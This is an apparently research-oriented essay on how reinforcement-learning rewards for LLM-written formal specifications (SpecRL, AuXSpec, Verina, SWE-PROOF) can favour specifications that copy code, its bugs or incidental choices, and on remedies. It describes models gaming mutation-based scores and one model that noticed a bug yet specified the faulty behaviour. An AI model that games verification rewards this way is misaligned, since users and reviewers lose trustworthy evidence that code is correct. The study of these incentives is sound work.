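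Wang and colleagues included only programming-contest problems with a single accepted answer in AuXSpec. For such problems, a correct tautological specification and a correct declarative one allow the same outputs. The data therefore show how often models write algorithms into specifications, but not how often those algorithms rule out something a user would accept.

### Does running the specification favour copies?

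SpecRL and AuXSpec both score specifications by running them, but this need not favour specifications that look like programs. The specification only has to accept or reject a given output, whereas the executable specifications that Hayes and Jones criticised have to produce one. The intended specification of `FindMax` can check an output by comparing `a[i]` with each element in turn, so being runnable gives `Scan` no advantage over it.

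Including an algorithm in a specification helps when a condition covers a very large or infinite set of possibilities. To check that a route is the shortest, a computer could compare it with every other route, but a large network has far too many. It is much faster to compute the shortest distance with a standard algorithm and compare the lengths. If a specification earns points only if it runs within a time limit, a model writing one has a good reason to include the algorithm.

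AuXSpec's training data give some idea of how often this might matter. The pipeline that wrote them was told to ignore whether a postcondition could run. Lean could run only 35.5% of the resulting postconditions directly, even with some help from a model. Of the other 1,958, 1,343 covered unbounded sets, such as all natural numbers or all lists. All 1,958 needed separate executable versions, and 1,607 of those versions work by enumeration. This supports Fuchs's view that most specifications can be made to run without first solving the problem.

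But enumeration works only on small inputs. One problem asks how many subsequences of a list consist of some 0s, then some 1s, then some 2s. Its executable specification tries every subset of positions, 64 for a list of six numbers and more than a million for a list of twenty. The problem allows lists of up to 100,000. A model therefore has little reason to include an algorithm in its specification unless the specification will be run on long inputs or under tight time limits.

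AuXSpec avoids most of this pressure by giving each specification two postconditions, a declarative one for people and proofs and an executable one for tests. A theorem states that the two agree on every valid input. In the training data, the proof of this theorem had a median length of 112 lines when the executable version was separate. Wang and colleagues left these proofs out of the training loop because requiring one for every answer would have taken too many resources. After training, they checked one accepted specification for each problem the trained models solved, and the theorem held for 99.2% of these specifications.

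Better tools might make the second version unnecessary. *agile specifications* (2009) suggested that twenty years of progress since Hayes and Jones might allow interpreters to execute declarative specifications directly. SpecRL has only one version of each specification, which must work for both the proof and the tests. Dafny can run conditions that cover a limited range, such as the indices of an array, so the intended specification of `FindMax` runs unchanged. Dafny may not be able to run a specification that says no shorter route exists, and for such programs a copy of the search is the easiest specification to run and to prove.

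## Can a specification fitted to the code still catch the code's mistakes?

A specification that copies the code copies its bugs as well, and the proof still succeeds. This problem goes beyond copies, because any specification that verifies must allow everything the program does. Suppose someone wrote the loop of `FindMax` with the wrong limit, so that it never looks at the last element:

```
while k < a.Length - 1 {
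```

The faulty program still correctly returns 1 on `[3, 5, 2, 5]`, but on `[1, 9]` it returns 0, the index of the smaller element. The intended specification rules out that output, so no choice of loop invariants will make the program verify.

Adding a precondition that excludes such arrays would make it verify, but the specification would then allow any output for them.

A completeness score makes matters worse. A system like SpecRL would run the faulty program on `[1, 9]`, record 0 as the observed output and treat every other output as wrong. The only other valid index is 1, the correct answer. The exact specification of the faulty program rejects it:

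```
ensures  a.Length == 0 ==> i == -1
ensures  a.Length == 1 ==> i == 0
ensures  a.Length > 1 ==> 0 <= i < a.Length - 1
ensures  a.Length > 1 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length - 1 ==> a[k] <= a[i]
ensures  a.Length > 1 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] < a[i]
```

Suppose the altered outputs are 1 and 2 for `[1, 9]`, and 0, 3 and 4 for `[3, 5, 2, 9]`, where the faulty program returns 1. Two of these five are the right answers. With SpecRL's weights, the rewards are:

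| Candidate specification | Verifies? | Altered outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | no | not run | 0.20 |
| Intended, with a precondition that excludes every array the loop gets wrong | yes | 0 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Weak: any valid index | yes | 2 of 5 | 0.70 |
| Exact, for the faulty program | yes | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |

The second candidate would be quite useful to a person, even though it scores lower than the weak specification. Its precondition requires some earlier element to be at least as large as the last one, which is so odd that a reader would probably check the loop.

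Bugs this obvious are probably rare in SpecRL's training data, because the programs come with specifications that accept all their observed outputs. The risk is greater when someone uses the trained model on unchecked code.

### Two ways a specification meets its program

How much this matters depends on what the specification is for. SpecRL specifies existing code, and Huang and colleagues assume that the code is the right standard. If it is, there is no bug to catch, and a specification fitted to the code can still help callers and readers. But a proof that the code meets that specification is not evidence that the code was right.

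In the other setting, a user asks a model for a program and gets both the code and a specification. If the model writes the specification from the request, the proof can catch slips in the code, such as a wrong loop limit, but not a misreading of the request that goes into both. Suppose a user wants the position of the largest element counted from 1, and the model counts from 0 in both the program and the specification. For `[3, 5, 2, 9]`, Dafny proves that the answer is 3, but the user wanted 4.

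AuXSpec pairs a declarative postcondition with an executable one. Wang and colleagues tried to prove the two equivalent for 3,037 problems, and the attempts exposed errors in 31 of them (1%). But two equivalent postconditions can share a misunderstanding. Experts reviewed 300 of the problems, all of which had already passed their test cases and several model judges, and found nine errors of this kind (3%). Nine is a small count, but in this dataset shared errors look at least as common as the ones a formal comparison can find.

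Generated tests can also share a specification's mistakes. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system that writes specifications from natural language and then tests them on many random inputs. The testing caught two of the seven errors that a model judge had missed. It missed errors where the generated test cases happened to satisfy the specification's wrong constraints.

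### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10% of programs are faulty, and a specification written independently of the code catches 90% of the faults. Then 1% of all programs are faulty but still pass verification.

Now suppose half the specifications merely copy the code. Of every 100 programs, 10 are faulty, and 5 of those have a copied specification that catches nothing. Of the other 5, an average of 0.5 escape. The total is 5.5%, more than five times as many as before. In general,

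escape rate = f × (c + (1 − c) × m)

where f is the share of faulty programs, c the share of specifications that copy the code, and m the share of faults that an independent specification misses. With c at one half, even a perfect independent specification would reduce the escape rate only to 5%, so it helps more to prevent copying than to improve the specifications that are already independent.

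The formula assumes that copying is equally common for faulty and correct programs. That is probably optimistic, because when a task is hard for a model, the model may be more likely both to get the code wrong and to restate that code as the specification. If 80% of the specifications for faulty programs were copies, 8.2% of all programs would be faulty and go undetected.

### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

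The 1% figure also assumes independence, an assumption people have tested on programs since the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening missile. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs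 eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen because people tend to make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions, which is where the loop that skips the last element goes wrong.

Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of making inaccurate statements about it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support the original finding. They gave the same task to agents built on 23 models, in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. In a run of a million inputs, two or more of these 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their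 failures were independent.

Most of the faulty programs shared one geometric error. The task asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them. If an agent had also written a specification that used the same wrong circle, the program would have passed verification.

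Partial independence still helps. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. They found that voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. So having one model write the code and another the specification should help, though it won't make their errors independent.

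All of this evidence is about pairs of programs. A specification like the intended one for `FindMax` states a condition on the answer without computing it, so it may avoid some mistakes that programs share, but it doesn't protect against a misread request.

### What models do when the code is wrong

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested the question most directly, using 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Three models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, received each program with its task description and no indication that the code was wrong. A specification faithful to the task should fail to verify against that code.

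| Outcome | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Not valid in the specification language | 979 |
| Fails to verify and matches the task | 676 |
| Fails to verify but does not match the task | 368 |
| Verifies because it follows the bug | 111 |
| Verifies because it is too weak to exclude the bug | 74 |
| Could not be classified | 501 |

Only a quarter of the attempts produced a faithful specification. Of the 185 that verified, 60% had adopted the faulty behaviour and the rest were too vague to exclude it. (The labels come from running each specification on up to 40 tests, and they agreed only moderately with human judgement.)

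A successful proof was still some evidence of correctness. With the same kind of prompt, 18.5% of specifications for correct programs verified, compared with 6.8% for faulty ones. If one program in ten were faulty, about 4% of the programs that verified would be faulty at those rates. That is lower than 10%, but much higher than most people would expect after a formal proof.

In programs without loops, 14% of the valid specifications followed the bug, compared with 3% in programs with loops, where few proofs succeeded. The 3% figure might therefore rise as models get better at proofs. On the other hand, Wang, Chen and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made them worse at noticing bugs.

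Even when the code is correct, a verifier can accept a specification that copies the code and fail to prove one that follows the task. In one of their examples, the task defines a growing diamond of cells, where each diamond is the previous one plus all the neighbouring cells. The program computes the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it put the same formula in the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the task, it wrote the step-by-step definition, and the verifier couldn't prove that the definition and the formula agree. Yet only the second specification could expose a wrong formula. If the program used 2n(n + 1) + 1 instead, a postcondition copied from it would verify just as easily.

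Repairing a specification after a failed proof can, but need not, make it match the program's bug. Wang, Chen and colleagues used a model as a judge, and stopped the repairs if it rated the specification faithful, even though the proof had failed. With up to three rounds of repair, the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek-v4-pro, but fell slightly for GPT-5.5, from 256 to 251. SpecRL's reward has no equivalent of that judge.

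Some models detect a bug and still write a specification that matches it. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, planted subtle bugs in C programs and read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 produced before writing each specification. When the original function names were kept, the model detected the bug in 110 of 150 attempts. In one palindrome checker, the comparison began one place past the last character. The model identified this error, reasoned that it had to annotate the code as given, and specified the faulty behaviour. When the prompt said that the code might contain bugs and asked for the intended behaviour, the specifications came closer to it. So whether a model copies a bug depends partly on its instructions, and a reward that requires verification amounts to an instruction to follow the code.

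### The same problem in tests

Researchers have studied this more thoroughly for test oracles, the parts of a test that decide whether an output is right, such as an assertion that `FindMax` returns 1 for `[1, 9]`. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) asked models whether given assertions were correct. DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of the correct assertions when shown the correct code and its surrounding class, but only 39% when shown a faulty version of the code. The researchers conclude that such models mainly capture what a program does, which makes them better suited to detecting later changes than existing bugs.

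Those models are now old, but newer studies have found similar results. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, cite a July 2026 study in which tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%. They also planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of these tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct version.

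Even those few would normally be lost, because test generators usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and a test that reveals a fault in that code fails on it. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them. Discarding failing tests has the same effect as requiring a specification to verify against the code, because whatever remains either permits the bug or requires it.

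A good mutation score doesn't show that a specification can catch mistakes already in the code. Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, found that model-written assertions gave tests an average mutation score of 43%, close to the 45% for the developers' own assertions. Before computing the score, they removed every generated assertion that failed on the current code. This is sensible for measuring how well the assertions would detect new faults, but it also removes any assertion that failed because it had detected a fault already in the code.

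### What a fitted specification can still do

Detecting new faults is valuable in itself. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) reports that a verifier could reject over three-quarters of a program's faulty mutants using model-written specifications that hold for the original program. The exact specification of the faulty `FindMax` would also catch a later edit that made the function return the smallest element.

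A fitted specification can also help expose the old bug, if someone has stated the intended behavior elsewhere. In the auction example, `HighestPrice` guarantees that no bid exceeds the price it returns. The proof of that guarantee fails when it relies on the exact specification of the faulty `FindMax`, because the last bid might be higher. Since the fitted specification describes the faulty behavior accurately, the bug surfaces at the first caller whose specification someone wrote from the requirements. If a model fits the caller's specification to the code as well, that specification will describe the price as the highest of all the bids except the last, and everything will verify.

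A short fitted specification, read as documentation, can draw attention to odd behaviour. Someone who reads that the result is always less than `a.Length - 1` may well ask why. Granberry and colleagues are less hopeful, noting that people may overlook errors in specifications as easily as errors in code.

### What it costs later

The specification becomes a nuisance when somebody changes the program. Given the exact specification of the faulty `FindMax`, Dafny rejects an edit that changes `>` to `<`, which is a real mistake. It also rejects an edit that changes `>` to `>=`, which many users would never notice, and an edit that corrects the loop limit. All three appear as failed proofs, so the developer has to work out which is which.

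Charoosaei and colleagues measured how long this kind of obstacle lasts in tests. They followed the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later changes to each library. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still accepted the fault and would have failed if it were corrected. In one case from SciPy, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test required that error. A developer who repaired the check would have seen the test fail and might reasonably have suspected that the repair was wrong.

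An exact specification can also reject a correct change to a correct program. If someone speeds up a correct `FindMax` by splitting the array among several processors and keeping whichever maximum arrives first, the exact specification rejects the new version because it may choose a different element when several tie for the maximum. The developer must then either add code to restore the old order or show that no caller relies on it.

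If the model writes a new specification after every edit, the proofs no longer fail, but they also can't detect unwanted changes, because the new specification fits the new code whether or not the edit was a mistake.

That leaves review by a person, where a short specification should save the most work. A reviewer can check the intended specification of `FindMax` directly against the request, but must follow the whole loop to understand the one that copies the code. Granberry and colleagues say of a similar specification that its users "might as well read the code itself". If the copy came from the faulty program, its recursion would stop at `k >= |s| - 1` instead of `k == |s|`. A reviewer who compared it with the code would find the same limit there and might conclude from the match that both were right.

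## How can a score reward strength without rewarding accidents?

A mutation score goes up whenever a specification rejects something, even a correct answer. The most direct correction is to score the specification both for rejecting wrong outputs and for accepting correct ones, including some that the reference implementation never returns.

### Scoring acceptance as well as rejection

Take the ten altered outputs for `FindMax` again, of which the user would accept four: the other tied index for `[5, 5, 2]` and for `[7, 7]`, and both results for the empty array. SpecRL's reward would treat all ten as outputs to reject. Suppose a specification must instead accept those four and reject the other six:

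| Specification (all verify) | Wrong outputs rejected | Acceptable outputs accepted | Tests passed | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Weak: any valid index | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Intended | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Intended, plus the tie-break | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Exact | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

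The intended specification now passes every test, while the exact one passes only six. In a group of two exact and six intended specifications, SpecRL's algorithm would give the exact ones an advantage of −1.73 and the intended ones +0.58, the earlier figures with their signs reversed. Because the algorithm rescales the scores, a single output that a specification should accept would have the same effect in such a group, provided it exposes the accident.

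Adding up the results of the two kinds of test makes the total depend on how many of each kind there are. With sixty wrong outputs and four acceptable ones, the exact specification would pass 60 of 64 tests. Multiplying the share of wrong outputs rejected by the share of acceptable outputs accepted avoids this. The intended specification then scores 1, the weak one 0.67 and the one with the tie-break 0.5, while `ensures true` and the exact specification both score 0.

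The test outputs that a specification should accept can't all come from the reference implementation. Every specification in the table accepts what `FindMax` returns on the four inputs, because Dafny has already proved that each one accepts whatever the program returns on any allowed input. Positive tests taken from the same program therefore add nothing to a successful proof. Only a correct output that the program doesn't return can distinguish the intended specification from the exact one.

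Verina, the Lean benchmark by Ye and colleagues, has positive tests, which a specification should accept, and negative tests, which it should reject. The median across its 189 problems is 5 positive and 12 negative tests. The negative tests are altered versions of the positive ones, at least three for each unless the output is a Boolean, and the reference specification must reject them all. If that specification is the intended one for `FindMax`, the pair `[7, 7]` and 1 can't become a negative test, so a model gains nothing by forbidding it. Verina also has negative tests for invalid inputs. The empty array would be such an input, and the exact specification would fail that test because it allows the empty array.

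Verina's positive tests are less likely to catch a tie-break. The reference implementation has to pass them, so each input probably appears only with the output that implementation returns. Before running any tests, the evaluator uses a language model to try to prove that the generated postcondition accepts everything the reference postcondition accepts. It also looks for a proof of the opposite, which would expose the tie-break. If neither attempt succeeds, the verdict depends on the tests. A second positive test pairing `[7, 7]` with 1 would expose the tie-break with much less work.

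The Codeforces benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues has a better source of alternative answers: the programs that contestants attack with hacks. The site's checker sorts each program's output into a list to accept or a list to reject, regardless of whether it matches the official solution's output. On average, a problem has 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones.

Their results also show why acceptance tests aren't enough by themselves. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed all the input and output acceptance tests on 76.6% of the problems, but that fell to 57.8% when the specifications also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure fell from 82.4% to 77.8%.

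The main difficulty with two-sided scoring is that it needs a checker for every training problem, and a checker is close to being the right answer. For `FindMax`, a checker would test that the index is valid and that no element is larger than the one it points to, which is the intended postcondition written as a program. Supplying checkers is practical for programming contests, where people have already written them, but much less so for SpecRL's collection of Dafny programs. A model trained on problems with checkers might also learn to leave unrequired choices open on problems without them.

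### Using several correct programs

Without a checker, one can require the specification to hold for more than one correct program. The original `FindMax` and its `>=` variant both verify against the intended specification, but the variant fails against the exact specification.

Each extra program rules out only the accidents it does not share. For `[5, 5, 5]`, the two versions return 0 and 2, so both verify against a specification that requires the index of either the first or the last maximum, even though it forbids 1, which is also the index of a maximum. Both versions return -1 for an empty array, so neither rules out a specification that requires -1 there.

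Collecting more programs is a slow way to find accidental details if most programmers make the same choice. If a share s of correct programs differ from the reference on some detail, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all agree with it is (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at 10%, five programs would miss the difference 59% of the time, and it takes 22 to bring that below 10%. Asking for a program that breaks ties differently, then checking that it is correct, is probably more efficient. Each program also needs its own loop invariants before Dafny can verify it. Running the programs and adding their outputs to the acceptance tests avoids that work, but checks only the chosen inputs.

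*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) combines labelled programs with several other checks. It starts from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects, each with the fix the maintainers adopted. For every problem, language-model agents write a specification of the corrected behaviour and a reference implementation modelled on the fix. They do this separately for three verification systems: Velvet, Lean, and Nagini, which checks annotated Python. The same method covers most of the 266 Python tasks in a second collection, SWE-bench Pro.

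A specification enters the benchmark only if it survives attacks from both sides. To show that it is too weak, an agent tries to write a faulty implementation that still verifies. To show that it is too strong, an agent looks for an input on which the specification and the repository's code disagree. The second attack catches specifications that are false of the code, but not ones that copy its accidents. If the repository contained `FindMax`, the exact specification would agree with it on every input. (Ma and colleagues call a specification sound if it is not too strong, which is what Verina calls complete.)

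The mutation check makes one small change at a time to the reference implementation and requires at least 80% of the mutants for each specification to fail verification. Ma and colleagues did not require 100% because some mutants change only things that the specification deliberately leaves open, and a specification that rejected those would be fitted to one way of writing the answer. Few specifications use this allowance. Of the 2,133 to which the check applied, 1,996 (94%) rejected every mutant.

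According to the paper, the verifiers in this check rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants, a rate of 99.17%, but those counts give 98.85%. The printed rate matches a denominator of 25,374, the rejected mutants plus the 211 that survived. The other 83 mutants, all from Nagini, are in neither group, perhaps because the verifier reached no verdict on them. Nagini's own printed rate of 98.01% has the same problem and drops to 97.10% when all its mutants are counted. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, but it is another case where the score depends on how one counts inconclusive proofs.

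The labelled suites are the part most relevant to accidents. Each specification comes with a set of candidate implementations and the verdict that each one must receive:

| Kind of candidate | Required verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped like the implementations that the project's tests exercise | verifies | 2,368 |
| Correct, but written differently from the reference | verifies | 5,486 |
| Wrong, including the original bug | fails | 15,628 |

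All 23,482 candidates received the required verdict. Running them took 87 hours of prover time, compared with 8.4 hours to verify the specifications themselves.

A specification that includes a rule for breaking ties would fail this test if one of the correct candidates broke a tie differently. But the differences that Ma and colleagues describe are reordered statements, inlined helper functions and different algorithms, which may well leave every output unchanged. For example, the exact specification of `FindMax` accepts the version that scans from the right, since that also returns the first maximum. The test can expose accidents only if some of the 5,486 correct candidates return different results, and the procedure doesn't require this.

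Models do much worse without these checks. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the bug report and the repository, and had three model judges audit the specifications it wrote. On average across the three verification systems, 56% passed. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of the specifications, was omitting part of the behaviour that the fix had to establish. About 13% were too strong for a correct implementation to satisfy. As in the studies of overly strict specifications described earlier, this last figure covers specifications that contradict the corrected code, not those that copy accidents from it.

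In another experiment, the model wrote both a specification and a fix. The specification failed the audit in 92% of the cases where the fix didn't solve the problem and in 51% of those where it did. These percentages come from a different set of specifications, so they can't be combined with the 56%. The judges did not see the fix, which makes the association between the two failures more convincing, although a hard problem could still cause both the specification and the fix to fail. The association comes mostly from specifications that omit required behaviour, and less from ones that are too strong.

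### Choosing mutants by what the task requires

Another correction keeps the ordinary mutation score but counts a mutant only if something other than the reference implementation shows that it is wrong. Verina uses a reference specification for this, and the Codeforces benchmark uses a checker. Ma and colleagues also require each specification to reject the old, buggy code. That code is a mutant that is wrong almost by definition, since each of their problems begins with a complaint about what it did.

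Ma and colleagues use the projects' own tests to judge the attacks on their specifications. In one bug report, Django, a web framework, did not clear an object's identifier after deleting the object from the database. An agent wrote twenty implementations meant to exploit gaps in the specification, and one passed verification. It cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed. Ma and colleagues turned this version into a real change to Django, and it passed all 41 tests used to judge the task. They concluded that the specification should accept it.

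They also checked a rejection in the same way. The specification had rejected a different candidate, which got the number of deleted rows from the database's own records. The corresponding change to Django failed a test that allows only one database query, because reading the records takes a second one. Here the specification was strict about something the project does require.

Tests can also require things that a user never asked for. A function in the scikit-learn library returns a list of thresholds whose first entry is only a placeholder. Someone reported that this entry could exceed 1, which makes no sense for a probability, and suggested limiting it to 1. The maintainers replaced it with infinity instead, and the tests require that value. A filter based on those tests would label the proposed output of 1 as wrong. Ma and colleagues kept infinity in their specification because a verified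 program could otherwise fail the tests. They recorded that the specification reveals more than the public report does.

A case like the -1 in SpecRL's `Max` affects the audit. Django's date widget crashed when a user entered an enormous year. The adopted fix returns the text "0-0-0", which the form then rejects as an invalid date. In one run, Claude's specification required only that the widget use some fallback instead of crashing, and all three judges rejected it because it didn't require that exact text. They may have been right, since the text makes the form report an error, but only someone who knows how the surrounding program uses the text can see that it matters.

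As the earlier calculation showed, filtering by requirements removes the incentive to specify accidents but doesn't create an incentive to avoid them. Whoever filtered the outputs has already decided which ones are acceptable, so turning those into acceptance tests takes almost no extra work, and it lowers the exact specification's score.

That step requires more confidence in the labels. Suppose a reviewer wrongly decides that 0 is an acceptable answer for `[1, 9]`. If the system discards that output, the intended specification passes nine tests out of nine and the weak one passes eight. If the output becomes an acceptance test, both pass nine out of ten, so one wrong label eliminates the intended specification's lead. A reviewer who can't classify an output should therefore drop it rather than guess.

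Labelling a whole training set takes a long time. SpecRL's main collection has 54,284 altered outputs, which would take one person about 900 hours at a minute each. People could label only the outputs that some verified specifications in a group accept and others reject, because the rest can't change how those specifications rank. These outputs are also the most likely to involve a tie, an order or a value for bad input.

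### Declaring what must be determined

Hardware engineers have faced the same problem for longer. They describe a circuit with a list of properties and want to know whether the list is complete. *Have I Written Enough Properties?* (Katz, Grumberg and Geist, 1999) compares the properties with the design and reports any behaviour that the properties allow but the design never shows. Like SpecRL's score, this method treats every choice the designers made as something to specify.

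Later methods let the engineer say which choices matter. *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) presents an analysis that looks for situations in which the properties leave an output unconstrained. The analysis needs no design to compare with, and the engineer can mark the cases that are meant to stay open. Bormann's thesis, *Vollständige funktionale Verifikation* (2009), describes a method in which the engineer lists which outputs must be determined and when. For instance, a data output may need a definite value only while another signal indicates that the data are valid. The tool then checks that any two designs that satisfy the properties agree on those outputs at those times.

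The same idea works for `FindMax`. The user needs a definite largest value but doesn't mind which index holds it, so the declaration is that `a[i]` must be determined and `i` need not be. Dafny can check this by comparing two calls:

```
method SameValue(a: array<int>)
  requires a.Length > 0
{
  var i := FindMax(a);
  var j := FindMax(a);
  assert a[i] == a[j];
}
```

This is DafnyCert's two-call test, applied only to the part of the output the user cares about. With the intended specification, the assertion holds even if the two indices differ, because neither element can be larger than the other. With the weak specification, the assertion fails because the calls could return indices 0 and 1 for `[1, 9]`.

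If `FindMax` is correct, verification and the check together guarantee, without any mutants, that every index the specification allows holds a maximum. Verification shows that the specification allows the index `FindMax` returns, and the check shows that every other allowed index holds the same value. A reward could be based on these two tests alone. A specification that includes the tie-break would also pass, but it would earn nothing extra.

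Many of the accidents described earlier fit this pattern. For a directory listing, the specification must determine the files but need not determine their order. For a shortest route, it must determine the length but not the route. This approach works less well when acceptable answers have no convenient feature in common. If 2.5 can be rounded either way, the results 2 and 3 share little except being acceptable, and declaring which results are acceptable means writing the specification itself. A model rewarded for strength shouldn't write the declarations, since it could declare that everything must be determined.

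To penalise a specification for fixing the tie-break, a system has to test whether the specification leaves the choice open. The negative assertions in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* do this, and they exposed Claude's first-match clause in `LinearSearch`. In a binary-search example, the array `[1, 4, 4, 6]` contains 4 at positions 1 and 2. Dafny must be able to prove that a search for 4 returns 1 or 2, but must fail to prove which.

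Someone has to think of each choice and write the assertions for it, and each one needs another run of the verifier, which took about 10 seconds on average in those experiments. More seriously, Dafny can fail to prove a true statement. The tests in that dataset often need extra hints before Dafny can prove even ordinary assertions, so a specification that settles the tie indirectly might pass a negative test because Dafny doesn't find the proof. If the specification can run, it is safer to evaluate it on `[7, 7]` with 0 and again with 1, and require it to accept both.

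### Caps, length penalties and hidden code

The remaining corrections need less information about the task and are less precise as a result. Capping the reward, as Re:Form does with a stored reference and the checkpoint-assertion method does with a threshold, removes the incentive to strengthen a specification beyond a certain point. A cap on the mutation score itself would have to be 60% on the ten altered outputs for the intended specification to reach it. The odd specification from earlier, which allows the index of the smallest element but fixes two accidents, scores 80% and would also get full marks. Accidents can therefore still make up for missing requirements under a cap.

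A length penalty can discourage accidents, which usually take extra clauses, but it can also discourage real requirements. In the `FindMax` example, the clauses for the maximum, the tie-break and the -1 each add exactly 0.10 to the reward, so a penalty large enough to discourage the accidents would also discourage specifying the maximum, the most important requirement.

In other cases, a specification that includes the accident is shorter than the intended one, or about as short. `r == files`, which fixes the order of a directory listing, is shorter than `multiset(r) == multiset(files)`, which allows any order, and `i == -1` is about as short as `i < 0`. Length penalties are better suited to discouraging specifications that copy the code, such as the 11-line one built around `Scan`.

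Deleting only the clauses that nothing uses is more selective than counting clauses. When the negative-assertion researchers did this to verified programs, they removed 58% of the annotation lines, at 1.4 seconds per line, and reduced the excess length over human-written solutions from 63% to 11%. Much of what they removed was probably leftover help for the verifier, but the same procedure can remove accidents from specifications.

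In the auction system, this procedure would delete the tie-break from `FindMax` if `HighestPrice` were the only caller and keep it if `Winner` also called it. Both results are right. But the procedure can only be as good as the existing callers and tests. If `FindMax` had neither, the procedure would delete the whole postcondition, because a method with no postcondition still verifies.

Hiding the code from the model that writes the specification prevents it from copying the code directly. Verifying the result still requires loop invariants, which depend on the code, so the work would have to be split. One model would write the precondition and postcondition from the task description, and another would see the code and add the invariants without changing what the first model wrote. SpecRL couldn't do this with its present data because its prompts don't describe the task.

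Evidence is mixed on whether models write better specifications when given the code. Ye and colleagues found that including the reference code made little difference and sometimes made the specifications worse, but on POSTCONDBENCH, GPT-5 wrote far fewer complete specifications from comments alone than from comments and code together. The quality of the descriptions probably explains much of the difference. Ye and colleagues rewrote theirs to state the inputs, outputs and purpose in detail, with a median of 110 words, while the comments in POSTCONDBENCH came from ordinary projects. Ye and colleagues also told models to constrain the code's behaviour without replicating its implementation. They found no specifications that simply reused the code, although the models weren't being trained to maximise a mutation score.

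If the reward still comes from one program's outputs, a model can learn to guess accidents it can't see. Most programs that look for a maximum probably scan from the left and keep the first one they find. With the ten altered outputs, a specification that requires the first maximum scores 0.90 if the hidden program returns it and 0.20 if it doesn't, because the proof then fails. A specification that leaves the choice open scores 0.80 either way, assuming the proof succeeds. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score if more than about 86% of the programs return the first maximum. Hiding the code would remove the incentive to specify unusual accidents, but a model could still learn to require the common ones.
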